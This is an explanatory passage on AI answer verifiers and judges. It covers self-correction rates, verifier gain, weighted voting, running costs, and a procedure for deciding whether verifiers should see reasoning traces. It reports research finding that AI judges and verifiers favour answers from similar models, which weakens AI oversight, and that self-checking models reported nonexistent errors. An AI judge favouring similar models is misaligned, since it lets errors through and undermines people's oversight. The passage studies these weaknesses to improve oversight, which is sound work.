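Retries without outside information can do more harm than good. When models criticised their own formation-energy predictions without tools, they fixed 35 answers and spoiled 55. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) told small models only that their answer was wrong and asked for another.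 The average gain was 2.45%, and some of it came from multiple-choice questions, where ruling out one option makes guessing easier.

The same kind of retry can repair wrong answers and damage correct ones at very different rates in different models. Reitich gave two small models each other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but damaged 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and damaged only 10 of its 173 correct ones.

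A verifier might have made the first of these retries worthwhile. At Llama's rates, retrying raises accuracy only if more than 41% of the retried answers are wrong, and only 16% of all its answers were. If the same rates held for rejected answers, retrying only those rejected by a verifier with 60% precision would have raised accuracy. That assumption needs testing, because the answers a verifier rejects may be unusually hard to fix.

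### Choosing among several answers

A verifier can have a high AUROC and still be unable to choose between answers to the same question. For example, it might score every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. Iyengar found that the R2E-Gym agent's verifier had an AUROC of 0.79 across all problems but 0.75 within individual problems. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore reports best-of-N accuracy separately from AUROC.

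The best way to choose an answer also depends on the task. On MATH-500, Iyengar got 86–93% of problems right by picking the answer with the highest combined score from an ensemble of verifiers, compared with about 81% when language-model judges picked the answer. On GPQA's science questions, picking by combined score got about 43% right, while a single call to a judge got 46–49%.

Adding judge calls doesn't always help. Using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of one gained up to 4.8 points on GPQA but almost nothing on MATH-500. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote often confirmed the mistake.

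Verifier scores can be more useful for weighting votes than for picking a single solution. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to score solutions. Their weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 32 solutions per question.

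| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Highest score | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote | 68.8 | 65.0 |

The classifier read the written solutions but not the raw thinking, which Montgomery and colleagues removed in both training and testing. It could therefore improve on a vote without reading the full trace, although they did not test it on answers alone.

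### Verifier gain and similar models

Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier by its "verifier gain":

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the 1,000-answer example, the answer-only verifier accepts 720 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 90% of its accepted answers are correct and its gain is 10 points. The trace-reading verifier accepts 760 correct answers and 110 wrong ones. Its accuracy is slightly higher, but its gain is 7.4 points.

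Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of answering models and verifiers. The answering model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the improvement from this procedure, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

Verifier gain can still overstate what resampling achieves. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and the verifier rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. On single attempts, 69% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 50% of all answers, so the gain is 19 points. But if the model retries each question until the verifier accepts an answer, it still ends up with one correct answer and one wrong one, and accuracy stays at 50%. Verifier gain therefore measures the benefit of withholding rejected answers more directly than that of replacing them.

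Lu and colleagues found that self-checking gave the smallest gains, and that training for reasoning reduced them further. After this training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but were more useful for checking answers from other model families.

They measured how similar two models were by converting their solutions into vectors and comparing them. Verifiers accepted more errors from similar models, and for verifiers from other families, the gain fell significantly as similarity rose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar bias in judges' scores. A judge's score for a model had an average correlation of 0.84 with the model's similarity to the judge. The relationship remained after accounting for the models' accuracy, which makes it less likely that the judges simply preferred better models.

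It is unclear whether hiding the reasoning would reduce this bias. Lu and colleagues gave the verifier the full response and asked whether its reasoning was sound, so they had no answer-only condition. Jin and colleagues found that models favoured their own answers to medical questions even when they saw no reasoning. Using a verifier from a different model family is therefore a safer remedy than hiding the reasoning.

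### Running costs

Lee and colleagues measured how long their four trained verifiers took to check a solution to an MMLU-Pro question.

| Verifier | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|
| Classifier ORM | 0.0005 |
| Classifier PRM | 0.0005 |
| Generative ORM | 0.0571 |
| Generative PRM | 0.0306 |

Checking a thousand solutions would take half a second with either classifier and about a minute with the generative outcome reward model (ORM). The generative process reward model (PRM) was faster than the generative ORM because it stopped at the first step it marked as wrong.

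The difference is much larger with long solutions to competition problems. On one graphics processor, Montgomery and colleagues needed 1,434 seconds to generate 32 solutions to an AIME problem. Their classifier scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds, while a generative verifier that checked each solution twice took 3,423.7 seconds. Part of this difference comes from model size, since the classifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the generative verifier had 32 billion.

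All these verifiers read the reasoning, so the figures don't measure how much time a developer would save by leaving it out. But they suggest that writing a check takes far longer than reading a solution. An answer-only judge that has to work through the problem could easily take longer than a classifier that reads the whole trace. A developer could also spend that time generating more samples. Montgomery and colleagues found that the classifier combined with voting beat the generative verifier on AIME 2025 at every time budget below 22.5 minutes per problem.

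### A procedure for deciding about the trace

The following procedure is a recommendation drawn from the evidence. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Have the verifier judge each answer without the trace, and record its verdict and score. Let it reason first, and include the answer confidence if it is available.
2. In a separate call, show the verifier the same material plus the trace, and record the new verdict and score.
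3. On a labelled sample, examine the verdicts that changed.
4. Use part of the sample to reset the threshold for each version, with and without the trace.
5. Compare the two versions on the rest of the sample, separately for each kind of task. Keep the trace only where discriminability rises by enough to justify the cost.

Recording the verifier's first verdict before showing it the trace gives the developer a baseline that the reasoning can't influence. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, a judge was told to solve the question first, but its prompt already contained the explanation. That instruction recovered little of the lost error detection.

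The changed verdicts can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the totals. In the 1,000-answer example, the trace led the verifier to accept 90 answers it had previously rejected. Only 50 of them, or 56%, were correct, compared with 80% of all the answers. A developer should read some of the 40 incorrect ones to see whether their traces contained real evidence or only sounded plausible. The verifier also rejected 20 answers it had previously accepted, and half of those were wrong. With the retry rates above, acting on the new rejections and ignoring the new acceptances would give a net gain of 30 answers instead of 28.

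For retries, the best threshold follows from R and D, which the developer has to measure by retrying some of the rejected answers in the sample. For accepting or rejecting answers, it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The best threshold also depends on the model that wrote the answers. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 did.

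If discriminability stays about the same, the answer-only verifier with a new threshold can work about as well with a shorter prompt. If the sample is too small to tell, the sample needs more wrong answers, and until then the answer-only verifier is a reasonable default. It isn't suitable when the developer needs to know whether the reasoning or procedure is sound, since a verifier can't check that without reading it.

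The developer should repeat the comparison when the answering model, the verifier or the prompt changes. To limit the cost, the developer can run the verifier both ways on a small labelled sample and use only the better way on everything else.
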